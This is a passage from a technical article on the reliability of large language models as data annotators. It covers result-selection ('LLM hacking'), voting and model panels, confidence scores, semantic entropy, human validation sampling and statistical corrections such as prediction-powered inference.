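The errors described so far are accidental, but a researcher who wants a particular result can also try several models and prompts and report the one that gives that result. Baumann and colleagues call both the accidental and the deliberate version "LLM hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one is significant. In the deliberate version of LLM hacking, the researcher changes the labels instead, so the final analysis can look standard.

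The table shows the percentage of hypotheses for which at least one setup gave a chosen wrong result, out of those where that error was possible. In the last column, the wrong result had to appear with at least two prompts for the same model.

| Desired result | All 18 models | Seven best models | Seven best, two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant difference where there is none | 94.4 | 69.7 | 59.0 |
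| No significant difference where there is one | 98.1 | 68.1 | 61.4 |
| Significant difference in the wrong direction | 68.1 | 19.9 | 13.3 |

The figures in the first column come from roughly 90 or more attempts per hypothesis, many of them with models that no reviewer would accept. Running 90 independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive 99 percent of the time. The figures for the seven best models are more relevant, though they still come from about 35 attempts. Reversing a real effect was much harder with good models, but still possible for one in five real effects.

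Honest researchers can also select on the outcome, perhaps without noticing, if they try three prompts and keep the one whose results "make sense." For nearly every hypothesis, at least one setup also gave the correct conclusion, but researchers can't tell which one from the machine labels alone.

### How well the replications hold up

The error rates all treat the human labels as correct. In 14 of the 37 tasks, each text had only one label, so there was no second label to check it against. Some of these labels are matters of record, such as a politician's party, but others are judgements. Where the human label is wrong and the model's is right, the comparison records an error by the model. Removing disputed texts makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but leaves an easier set than most researchers face. The first bias raises the measured error rate while the second lowers it, and the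 published data don't show which is larger.

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, Hansen (2026) objects more generally to using human coders as the standard. Coders get tired, change their interpretation as they learn, and may be biased. Crowd workers may not do the work themselves. Hansen cites an estimate that 33 to 46 percent of them use language models for it. Averaging several coders' labels helps only if their errors point in different directions.

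Dell and Rambachan give a partial answer. They see validation as favouring a written criterion that others can inspect and dispute over a rule hidden inside a network, not as ranking people above models. In a companion lecture, *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples* (2026), they describe the ideal for text as a careful rubric that settles the hard cases in advance and that experts then apply. This standard is reasonable, but a single label from a crowd worker falls well short of it, so disagreement with such a label is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

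The significance threshold is a second problem. Baumann and colleagues tested whether the human and machine estimates differed by more than chance. They did in 58 to 66 percent of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model, but in only 42 to 52 percent of the false positives. So in about half of the false positives, the estimates didn't differ significantly, and the conclusion changed because only one of the two p-values fell below 0.05. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the estimates were equal, especially in small datasets. Even where the conclusion was right, the estimates differed significantly in 21 to 28 percent of cases.

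The team also allowed for chance in the human-labelled results by estimating how likely each effect was to be real. The overall risk of error stayed about the same, but with more false positives and fewer misses. The overall risk therefore seems fairly robust to this problem, while the split between the two types of error seems less so.

The choice of hypotheses may also matter. About half of them compare texts that contain a certain word, such as "economy", with texts that don't. A model reads that word while it labels the text, so the word can easily affect its errors. The other hypotheses group texts by something the model usually isn't told, such as the author's sex, although writing style can give clues. A study that compares authors may therefore be safer than the average suggests, but the paper's main results don't separate the two kinds of hypothesis.

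Finally, the models are old. GPT-4o was the strongest, and none is newer than 2025. Replies were also limited to 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning before the answer. Stronger models will probably make fewer errors, but the gains were already shrinking. In the Llama family, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut the rate of wrong conclusions by 13.7 points, and going from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by another 5. Ludwig and colleagues still found large differences between setups when they included two GPT-5 models, though both were small versions. Nobody has published a comparable test of today's best models, so the 31 percent should not be read as their error rate.

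### Training another model on the labels

Some projects have a large model label a few thousand texts and then train a smaller, cheaper classifier on those labels. Whether the errors carry over again depends on their pattern. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that a text like $x$ is truly positive. If the large model's errors depend only on the true class, its labels are positive with probability

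$$\tilde\eta(x) = \mathrm{Se}\,\eta(x) + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-\eta(x)).$$

A well-trained classifier learns this probability and flags a text when it exceeds one half, which happens when

$$\eta(x) > \frac{\mathrm{Sp} - 0.5}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}.$$

With a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, the cut-off is 0.53 instead of 0.5, so the classifier behaves almost as if it had learned from correct labels. It can be more accurate than the labels, because random errors contain no pattern to learn. If the sensitivity is only 60 percent, the cut-off rises to 0.82 and the classifier misses most borderline cases.

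Systematic errors carry over much more directly. If the large model flags harmless tweets that contain a certain slang word, the word helps predict the label and the classifier learns to use it. Testing the classifier on more machine labels would count this mistake as correct, since the test labels contain it too.

A large model that invents values for empty fields would produce training examples like the faulty ones from the Argentine court rulings, and a smaller model trained on them would learn to invent values too. A model trained on the OpenFACADES floor counts would probably learn to reproduce OpenStreetMap's values for tall buildings, including any errors.

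Baumann and colleagues expect the problems they found to affect any trained classifier used for annotation. They add that researchers have less room to choose a result with a classifier, because changing its labels requires retraining, while changing a language model's labels requires only a new prompt. This advantage is smaller when a language model produces the training labels, because the researcher can change the prompt before training the classifier.

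## Safeguards that need no human labels

Human labels are expensive, so many projects rely on safeguards that use only models, software and the source documents. These work well against nonexistent codes and labels that vary between runs, but they often miss a wrong label that a model returns every time.

### Voting over repeated runs

A project can label each item several times and keep the most common label. If there are two possible labels and each independent run is right with probability $p$, a vote of five is right with probability

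$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

| Chance that one run is right | Vote of 5 is right | Vote of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Over enough runs, a majority vote settles on the label the model gives most often, even if that label is wrong. If a task had two possible labels, and the model labeled half the items correctly in 60 percent of runs and the other half in 40 percent, accuracy would average 50 percent with or without voting, although voting would make the labels more repeatable.

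When a model answers with a one-word label, a majority vote over many runs mostly returns the model's most probable label, as does a single run at temperature 0. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested this on five text classification tasks with 3 to 151 labels. Across nine models, the majority of ten runs at temperature 0.5 was right 72.4 percent of the time on average, the same as one run at temperature 0. Voting is more useful when the model reasons before it answers, because different lines of reasoning can lead to different labels. It also helps when the provider doesn't let users lower the temperature.

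The size of the majority could also serve as a warning, but a weak one. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected by putting each question to a model 50 times. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and in 48 percent of those cases the answer was wrong. Annotation is usually easier than GPQA and GPT-4.1 is an old model, so this error rate won't carry over. But GPT-4.1 was also more consistent than its smaller version without being more accurate.

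Ding found that part of the agreement came from a preference for certain answer positions. Shuffling the options between runs would make that preference favor different answers, so a vote could average out some of its effect.

In *Old Experience Helps*, Li (2025) had three sizes of Llama 3.1 sort 816 biomedical papers into new findings, technical advances and interesting hypotheses. To check the labels, Li then reordered the options or asked what each paper was *not* mainly about, and 5 to 25 percent of the labels changed. Some of the changes under the negative question may have occurred only because it is harder to answer.

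Among the new findings, which made up 79 percent of the papers, labels that changed were less likely to be right. Among the 62 hypothesis papers, labels that changed were more likely to be right in several tests, probably because a model that strongly favours the common category will call a hypothesis paper a new finding however the options are arranged. Discarding every label that changes could therefore remove some of the few correct labels in a rare category.

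### Panels of different models

If different models make different mistakes, a vote among them could correct an error that one model makes on every run. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority choice of 100 people.

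Kohli calculated that the vote would have been right on about 94 percent of the pairs if the models had erred independently, but it was right on 72 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced less than one such pair.

If the errors of any two models have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, a panel of $k$ models is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

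independent votes. Here the correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth $9/(1+8\times0.391)\approx 2.2$ votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only $1/0.391\approx 2.6$.

Unanimous labels were more accurate, but some were still wrong. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and their label was correct for 290 of them (91 percent) and wrong for the other 29.

Some of these shared errors may come from doubtful reference labels. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and nine models that choose the runner-up on such a pair are not clearly wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates by small models, suggests that doubtful labels aren't the whole explanation. Removing items with suspect answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5 percent. The correlation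 between errors was 0.59 for different models and 0.91 for repeated answers from one model. By the formula above, 30 answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones if they come from different models, and 1.1 if they come from the same one.

A vote can also do worse than the best model in the panel. The last row of this table comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models. The other rows come from Kohli.

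| Task | Panel's accuracy | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better of two hypotheses | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Questions on Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because a researcher without human labels doesn't know which model is best. On the first set of sentence pairs, the nine models averaged 67.5 percent, so the vote gained 4.5 points over a model picked at random. A panel is therefore a reasonable way to avoid relying on a poor model. But a vote can miss correct answers that some of the models gave. On 98.4 percent of the legal questions at least one model was right, but nothing in the answers showed which one. When models got a question wrong, on average 87 percent of them chose the same wrong option.

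It is less clear how to choose a more varied panel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, as did more accurate models. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. Using models from several developers seems sensible, but the benefit may shrink as models become more accurate.

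### Sending only doubtful items to other models

Using a full panel of models multiplies the cost of every label. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, tried a cheaper method as part of SILICON, their workflow for annotation in management research. They measured how far the best model's first choice of label led its second. When the lead was small, they also had the second- and third-best models label the item and took a majority vote. By changing the cut-off, they could send anywhere from none to all of the items to the extra models.

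| Task | Kappa with experts: best, second, third model | Effect of adding the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns in customer-service dialogues | 0.74, 0.73, 0.69 | Best when all items were sent |
| Type of business proposal | 0.61, 0.58, 0.57 | Best when only some were sent |
| Product attributes in reviews | 0.55, 0.50, 0.48 | Best when only some were sent |
| Sense of connectedness in product descriptions | 0.69, 0.63, 0.63 | Little change |
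| Intent of each line in a dialogue | 0.43, 0.34, 0.25 | Labels got worse |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that on dialogue intent the two added models shared errors with each other, so they outvoted the best model when it was right. The added models were also much weaker, judging by their kappas, and this may also have contributed. On dialogue breakdowns, where the vote helped most, all three models were about equally good.

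This method still relies partly on human labels. Cheng and colleagues used expert labels to rank the models and to find the best cut-off for each task. Someone who applied the method without such labels could make the dataset worse, as happened with dialogue intent, and would have no way to notice.

### Confidence signals

To decide which items are doubtful, a project needs a confidence score for each label. It can get one by prompting the model for a score, by reading the probability that the model assigned to the label's tokens, or by repeating the request and counting how often the label recurs.

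None of these safeguards directly estimates the chance that a label is right. At temperature 1, the probability a model assigns to a one-word label is the share of runs that would return it, and counting repeated answers estimates the same share. The confidence a model states is also generated text, and in the audit by Reiter and colleagues, it predicted the model's other labels better than it predicted labels from people.

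These scores can still help to find errors if wrong labels tend to get lower ones. The usual measure is AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. Cook and Song compared several signals on the same tasks, with these averages:

| Signal | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
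|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence, five-step verbal scale | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Stated confidence, percentage | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if its label is right | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Token probabilities of the permitted labels | 0.76 | 0.22 |

The verbal scale had the lowest calibration error but was worse than token probabilities at separating right labels from wrong ones. Well-calibrated scores don't necessarily help find errors. A model that is right 72 percent of the time and assigns 72 percent confidence to every label is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are the same for right and wrong labels.

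Agreement did badly partly because ten answers at a low temperature measure confidence only coarsely. Suppose the model is choosing between two labels and gives one a probability of 90 percent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 that rises to almost 99 percent, and all ten answers will match 88 percent of the time. An item that starts at 99 percent will nearly always give ten matching answers too. The two items therefore have different token probabilities but usually the same number of matching answers.

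Stated confidence has a similar problem, because models tend to give a few round numbers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to judge whether texts were positive or negative and to state its confidence. The model used only eight values, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95 percent. With so many tied scores, a researcher can't pick out, say, the least certain 30 percent of labels to check.

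They improved this by using the probabilities of the digits. If the model writes "95" but gave some probability to other first and second digits, the score becomes the average of the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities. This produced hundreds of different values from a single request. But AUROC rose only from 0.66 to 0.67, so the main gain is finer control over how many labels to check.

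In their tests, stated confidence did better than token probabilities (0.66 against 0.62), the reverse of Cook and Song's result. The two teams calculated token probabilities differently, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the measurement method can change which signal looks better even when the answers are the same. Both teams found that agreement among repeated answers was the weakest signal. Merdjanovska and colleagues note that Claude's service doesn't return token probabilities, so that signal isn't always available.

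### Disagreement in meaning

Counting matching answers fails when the output is free text, because "angry" and "very annoyed" look like different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning first. If a share $\hat p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_k \hat p_k \ln \hat p_k.$$

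If seven of ten answers mean that a customer was angry and three that the customer was calm, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten mean the same thing, it is zero. With a fixed code list, the answers don't need to be grouped by meaning, so the entropy can be calculated directly from the label counts.

The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate and treats answers with low entropy as more trustworthy. But Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, where the model gives different wrong answers on different runs. It can't detect a made-up answer that the model repeats.

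Such repeated inventions can be very common. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models on seven datasets. Depending on the dataset, 39 to 99 percent of hallucinated cases had answers that all meant the same thing, so their entropy was zero. The highest figure came from summaries of financial texts about companies and people that are easy to confuse.

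Token probabilities detected some of these cases. When GPT-5.4 read amounts from handwritten cheques, a task close to ordinary data extraction, basic semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.50, while a score based on token probabilities reached 0.81. But 21 to 56 percent of hallucinations with a single meaning still looked more certain than a typical correct answer. No method was best on every dataset. A classifier can combine both kinds of signal, but training it requires labelled examples.

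Published scores for hallucination detectors may also overstate their value for annotation. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) retested 14 methods and found that they mostly detected replies in which the model had expressed uncertainty. A simple text search can find many of these replies, such as "I'm not sure." The methods gave lower scores to confident wrong values, which enter the dataset unnoticed.

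### Checking the output

Constrained decoding prevents a model from returning anything outside the code list. At each step, the software blocks every token that can't continue a label on the list. If the list contains "very positive" and "very negative", the model can write only "positive" or "negative" after "very".

Cook and Song found that restricting output to the permitted labels hardly changed accuracy, which was 72.3 percent with the restriction and 72.4 percent without it. Current models rarely break the format on such tasks. In the Gemma 4 family, unusable replies fell from 0.22 percent for the smallest model to 0.01 percent for the largest. The remaining errors, over a quarter of all labels, were permitted labels assigned to the wrong texts. Replacing the labels with single letters to save computing time lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

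Restricting a model to a list of labels can also hide missing evidence. Suppose a photograph doesn't show whether a street has lamps, and the model would answer "cannot tell" with 98 percent probability, "lit" with 1.5 percent and "unlit" with 0.5 percent. If the list contains only "lit" and "unlit", the software must choose between them. Their probabilities become 75 and 25 percent when rescaled to add up to 100, so "lit" looks like a fairly confident label even though the model originally gave it only 1.5 percent.

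Looking up codes in an official database has the same limit, because any real code passes. When Born and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the correct medical terms, most of the codes it returned that differed from the reference were real. A stricter script could fetch each code's official name and compare it with the term in the text, which should expose some gross mismatches.

The project can require the model to copy the sentence that supports each value it takes from a document, and then use a script to search for that sentence in the source. This exposes invented quotations, as long as the script ignores differences in spacing and line breaks. The search doesn't show whether the sentence supports the value. If a hospital note says "mother had type 2 diabetes", the model might copy those words and assign the patient the code for type 2 diabetes. The quotation is real and the code exists,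 but the label is wrong. Similarly, a model that fills in "frustrated" for one of Usman's customer-support tickets could quote the number of earlier contacts as its evidence.

A second model could judge whether the quotation supports the label. That would probably catch the mistake about the mother, but such judgements can be hard. In Kohli's first test, the nine models had to decide whether one sentence implied another, and their individual accuracy ranged from 64 to 72 percent on a deliberately difficult set. The second model may also make the same mistake as the first.

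### Supplying evidence and allowing "unknown"

Models have less need to guess when they have better evidence. In the Miami mapping experiment, richer descriptions and location context raised the scores, though the lopsided sample may explain part of the gain. For facts that the item doesn't contain, a project can use retrieval, in which software searches trusted documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt.

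*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines retrieval with a check on each claim. Llama 3.1 8B first answers from memory and scores its own answer. If the score is too low, the system searches specialist sources and then the open web, removes irrelevant documents, and writes a new answer. It splits that answer into claims and scores how well the documents support them. If the support is still too weak after both searches, it declines to answer.

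A second model compared the system's answers to 650 questions with those that Llama gave without help. The full system won up to 83.7 percent of the comparisons on one set of questions about who held a position at a given time. This shows that the answers usually improved, but a win rate doesn't measure how many false answers remained. The first step is also a weak point, because a model that is confidently wrong can skip the search.

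The system often failed when a question contained a false assumption, and tended to answer as if the assumption were true. Haque and colleagues recommend checking whether a question is answerable before searching. A required field in a form can cause the same problem when the document doesn't contain the value. For example, a search for the customer's mood may return passages about the customer that don't reveal it. Retrieval can also miss evidence that does exist, as it did for almost a fifth of the values in the Argentine court rulings.

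The model therefore needs to be allowed to leave a field empty. An "unknown" option should reduce invented values, but the model may also use it where it would have been right. Merdjanovska and colleagues' sentiment test shows how many correct labels can be lost to prevent a few errors. Withholding the least confident 23.6 percent of labels left a set that was 97.9 percent accurate. The next available cut-off withheld 39.7 percent and raised accuracy to 98.7 percent. By the reported counts, this second step removes about 140 more labels, of which only about 7 are wrong, so it loses roughly 19 correct labels for each error it prevents.

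That is worthwhile only if a false label does more than 19 times as much harm as a missing one. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, this corresponds to a confidence threshold above 95 percent. A map of wheelchair routes might justify such a threshold, but a survey of film reviews probably wouldn't.

Gaps can also bias a result, although they are at least visible. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients smoke and their notes all mention it, while only half of the 800 non-smokers' notes mention smoking. A model that does not guess returns "unknown" for the other 400 patients. A researcher who drops the unknowns will calculate a smoking rate of 33 percent (200 of 600) instead of the true 20 percent, even though every label is correct.

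### Which safeguards address which faults

In this table, an unsupported value is a permitted value for which the source contains no evidence. A stable misjudgement is a misreading of the source's evidence that the model repeats on every run.

| Safeguard | Unstable labels | Invented codes | Unsupported values | Stable misjudgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over runs of one model | Reduces | Only if they vary | Only if they vary | No effect |
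| Vote among different models | Reduces | Reduces | Corrects some | Corrects those that few models share |
| Confidence scores | Find many | Find some | Find some | Miss many |
| Code list or database check | No effect | Removes | No effect | No effect |
| Quotation matched to source | No effect | No effect | Exposes invented quotations | No effect |
| Retrieved evidence | Little effect | Nearly removes if it supplies the codes | Reduces if the search succeeds | Little effect |
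| "Unknown" option | Little effect | Reduces | Reduces, but adds gaps | No effect |
| Deterministic inference | Repeats one label | No effect | No effect | No effect |

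## Human checks and statistical correction

A wrong label that a model repeats on every run can get past all of these safeguards, so people have to label some of the items themselves. With a few hundred human labels, researchers can estimate how often a model errs and correct an estimate of how common a category is, but they can't correct the thousands of individual labels that nobody checked. Baumann and colleagues found that 48 of 85 papers recommending language models for annotation in the social sciences disregard validation.

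### Drawing the sample

A validation sample has to be random, because the error rate in the first 300 rows of a spreadsheet may differ from the rate in the rest. The simplest method is to let the model label everything and then have a script pick items at random for people to label. The sample then comes from the labels the study will use, including any that are wrong by chance on that run.

Törnberg insists that researchers validate only after settling on a prompt. Otherwise they use the same items to choose the prompt and to grade it. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on 100 items, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80 percent. Chance alone moves each score by about 4 points, so the best of 20 independent scores would average about 87 percent. The inflation is smaller with real prompts because they share many errors, but a project still needs one set of human labels for developing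 the prompt and a fresh set for the final check.

Rare categories need more care. Törnberg's practical minimum of 20 to 30 items per category gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a model gets 20 of 25 items right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 60 to over 90 percent. A random sample may also contain fewer than 20 items from a rare category. If 1 percent of tweets are hateful, 400 random tweets will include about four hateful ones.

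The researcher can instead sample separately from the items that the model flagged and the items that it didn't. Here is an example with 10,000 tweets:

| | Tweets | Checked | Hateful among those checked | Estimated hateful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 500 | 200 | 150 | 375 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 200 | 2 | 95 |

The estimated prevalence is 470 in 10,000, or 4.7 percent. Pooling the 400 checked tweets without weighting them would give 38 percent. The sample measures false alarms fairly well, but the estimate of missed tweets depends on only two tweets. The 95 percent interval for the number missed runs from about 12 to 340, so the model may find nearly all the hateful tweets or only about half.

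Törnberg also recommends validating each language or cultural context separately. Any groups that a study compares also need separate validation, since unequal error rates can create a false difference between them. In the earlier example, the model wrongly flagged 5 percent of the negative texts in one group and 10 percent in the other. If people checked 200 texts from each group, they would expect to find about 8 false alarms in one and 16 in the other. A standard test would detect that gap only about 40 percent of the time. A sample large enough to measure overall accuracy can therefore be too small to show whether error rates differ between groups.

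### When a check finds no invented values

Suppose people check 300 random items against their sources and find no invented values. If a share $p$ of all items contains one, the probability of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If a check of 300 items finds no invented values, the rate of invented values is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The upper limit after a clean check of $n$ items is about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean items. One invented value among 300 raises the limit to 1.6 percent, and three raise it to 2.6 percent. Even a rate just under 1 percent could mean almost 10,000 invented values in a dataset of a million records.

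The limit applies only to the model version, prompt and kind of data in the sample. A new version may fill in gaps that the old one left. Reiter and colleagues make a similar point about a method that estimates the quality of a model's relevance judgements by having people review 6 to 16 percent of them. The method keeps the model and prompt fixed, so it can't show whether the results would hold if either changed.

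Applying a measured error rate to new data can be just as much of a problem. Suppose 6 of 300 hospital notes don't mention whether the patient smokes, and the model correctly leaves all six fields empty. The overall rate of invented values is below 1 percent, but the model has had only six chances to invent one. By the same calculation, it could still fill in up to 39 percent of fields that should be empty. At another hospital, where 40 percent of notes lack the information, up to 16 percent of records could then contain an invented value. If missing information is the main concern, the sample should include many items that lack it.

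### Can a model replace an annotator?

People make errors too, so a model's error rate alone can't show whether it is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the model with individual annotators. At least three people label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, it compares how well the model's label and the left-out person's label agree with the labels of the remaining annotators. Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as annotator $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which annotator $j$ does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats annotator $j$ if a statistical test supports

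$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon,$$

after a correction for testing several annotators. It passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of model labels and lets a model pass even when it is somewhat worse than the human annotators. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose an expert does better than the model on 15 of 100 items, the model does better on 7, and they tie on 78. Ties count for both, so $\rho^h_j$ is 0.93 and $\rho^f_j$ is 0.85. The gap of 0.08 is significantly smaller than 0.2, so the model beats the expert under this test, even though the expert did better on more items.

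The result depends heavily on this allowance, $\varepsilon$. In experiments with ten datasets, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when $\varepsilon$ was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. With the recommended values, at least one of six models passed on nine of the ten datasets, counting every prompting method tried. A model can also pass on a whole task but fail on parts of it. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on colour-related features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

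Unbalanced labels can also make a poor model look good on this test. When people rated the factual consistency of summaries, they gave the top score 89 percent of the time. The small model Mistral-v3 also tended to give the top score, and it passed the test on this aspect, although its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

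The test works only if the same people label all the items, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The method repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement before and after. A model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by significantly less than 10 percent.

The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step prompts, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed (35 percent). Counting whichever prompting method worked best raises the figure to 47 percent, but this gives each model several chances to pass. Results varied widely by task, from every model passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews to none passing on loneliness. On loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90, and replacing one of the three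 human labels with a model's lowered it to 0.61 at best.

One of the datasets, a set of small photographs, also had known correct labels, so the team could compare passing with accuracy. Of the 9 setups that were at least as accurate as the people, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test picks out accurate models when the question has a clear answer.

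Passing the test means much less when the human annotators hardly agree. In simulations, a model that labelled at random started to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose weak annotators, and want every study to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed. A model that follows the majority view can also pass while ignoring a minority. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using models at all where disagreement between experts is itself meaningful.

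Even when the result is valid, passing the test justifies only using the model instead of recruiting another annotator of the same kind for the same task. Baumann and colleagues found that passing did not guarantee correct conclusions in later analyses. Those conclusions also depend on how the errors are distributed across the data.

### Subtracting the model's error

Prediction-powered inference uses the validation sample to correct the estimate itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (*Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023) developed it for any kind of machine prediction. Suppose a model labels 10,000 customer messages and marks 30 percent as complaints. People then label a random 400 of them. The model marks 31 percent of this sample as complaints and people mark 25 percent, so the model is 6 points too high. Subtracting those 6 points from the overall 30 percent gives a corrected estimate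 of 24 percent.

If $f_i$ is the model's label, $y_i$ the human label, $N$ the number of messages and $n$ the number checked, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\text{checked}} (f_i - y_i).$$

The corrected estimate is slightly below the human figure of 25 percent because the model flags, by chance, a slightly larger share of the 400 checked messages than of the full set, and the correction adjusts for that difference.

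The standard error depends on how often the model and people disagree. Suppose they disagree on 10 percent of the checked messages. That is 40 messages, of which the model wrongly marked 32 as complaints and missed 8. The variance of $f_i - y_i$ is $0.10 - 0.06^2 = 0.0964$, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0964}{400} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.016.$$

With the 400 human labels alone, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75/400} \approx 0.022$. Adding the model's labels reduces it from 2.2 to 1.6 points, which would otherwise take about 700 human labels. The corrected 95 percent interval runs from about 21 to 27 percent. Without the correction, the interval would run from 29 to 31 percent, which is much narrower but centered on a biased estimate.

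The formula assumes that the checked and unchecked items come from the same population. It also treats the two sets as separate samples, but drawing the 400 from the 10,000 makes little difference here.

A poor model can make this estimate worse than human labels alone. In the example, that happens when the disagreement exceeds about 19 percent. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adapting to the quality of the predictions. It multiplies the model's labels by a weight $\lambda$:

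$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\text{checked}} (y_i - \lambda f_i).$$

| Weight on the model's labels | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human labels only) | 25.0% | 2.2 points |
| 0.7 (about the best value here) | 24.3% | 1.4 points |
| 1 (full correction) | 24.0% | 1.6 points |

If the model's labels were useless, the best weight would be close to zero and the researcher would lose almost nothing by including them.

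### Correcting a regression

Researchers often want to relate a label to something else, such as the party of a bill's sponsor. Egami, Hinck and colleagues developed design-based supervised learning for this purpose in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). The researcher sets in advance each document's probability of getting a human label. A statistical model then learns to predict the human label from the language model's label and other information about the document. To avoid overfitting, it predicts each label using only human labels from other parts of the data.

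Each document then gets a corrected value, or pseudo-outcome:

$$\tilde y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat g_i).$$

Here $\hat g_i$ is the prediction, $\pi_i$ is the probability that the document gets a human label, and $R_i$ is 1 if it got one and 0 otherwise. The researcher uses these values in place of the labels in an ordinary regression.

The individual values can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. In the customer message example, with the model's own label as the prediction, each message had a 4 percent chance of being checked, so each correction counts 25 times. A checked message that the model wrongly marked as a complaint gets the value $1 + 25 \times (0-1) = -24$, and a checked complaint that the model missed gets 25. The model marked 3,000 messages as complaints. The 32 false alarms found in the checks subtract 800 and the 8 misses add 200, which leaves 2,400,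 or 24 percent as before.

The method works no matter how biased the model is, because $R_i/\pi_i$ averages 1 over the random selection, so the prediction cancels out on average, leaving the human label. But the researcher must know every selection probability, and none can be zero. If people check only messages the model flagged, the rest have a selection probability of zero, and no formula can correct for the complaints the model missed.

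In one regression simulated by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected labels with 90 percent accuracy produced 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. They then tested the correction method on 18 datasets. For 17 of these, the task was to estimate how common each category is. The table shows the typical error for three of them, in percentage points, with 100 human labels.

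| Task | Accuracy of model labels | Model labels only | Human labels only | Both, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

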